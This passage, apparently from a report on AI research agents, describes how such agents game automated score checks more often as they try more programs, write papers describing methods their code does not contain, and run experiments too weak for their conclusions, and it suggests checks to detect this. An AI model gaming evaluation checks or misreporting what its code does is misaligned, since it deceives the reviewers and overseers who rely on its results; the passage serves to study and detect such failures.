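More attempts make such exploits more likely. When the researchers let Science One test about 100 programs on the table problem, an automated check flagged almost none of them for gaming the score. It flagged about 50% with 200 tests and about 70% with 500. These were single experiments, but they suggest that a system that tries more programs needs a stricter check of how it got its score. Once somebody knows to look for this particular trick, a fixed rule could catch it by comparing each column's values before and after.

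The paper may also describe a different method from the one that produced the score. AutoResearchClaw described a scheduling system with a fast approximate cost model, but its code contained no such model and ran the full simulation every time. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) also report difficulty detecting fabricated descriptions when working with their own research system.

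Finally, the experiment may be too weak to support the conclusion, as with the gene correlations that Kosmos reported. Zhang and colleagues judged about half of the 117 papers too limited, for example because the agent used one small dataset or one random starting value. All three agents also tended to compare their methods with old ones, even when they mentioned newer ones elsewhere in the paper, and the numbers in such a comparison can all be correct.

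Faster hardware did not fix this. When Codex repeated eight of the topics on more powerful processors, the average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Some design gaps are easy to detect, however. The agents wrote down their planned experiments in advance, and between 18% and 33% of each agent's papers departed from the plan, for instance by leaving out a comparison. A program could list the planned experiments that have no results, but a person would have to judge whether the plan was good.
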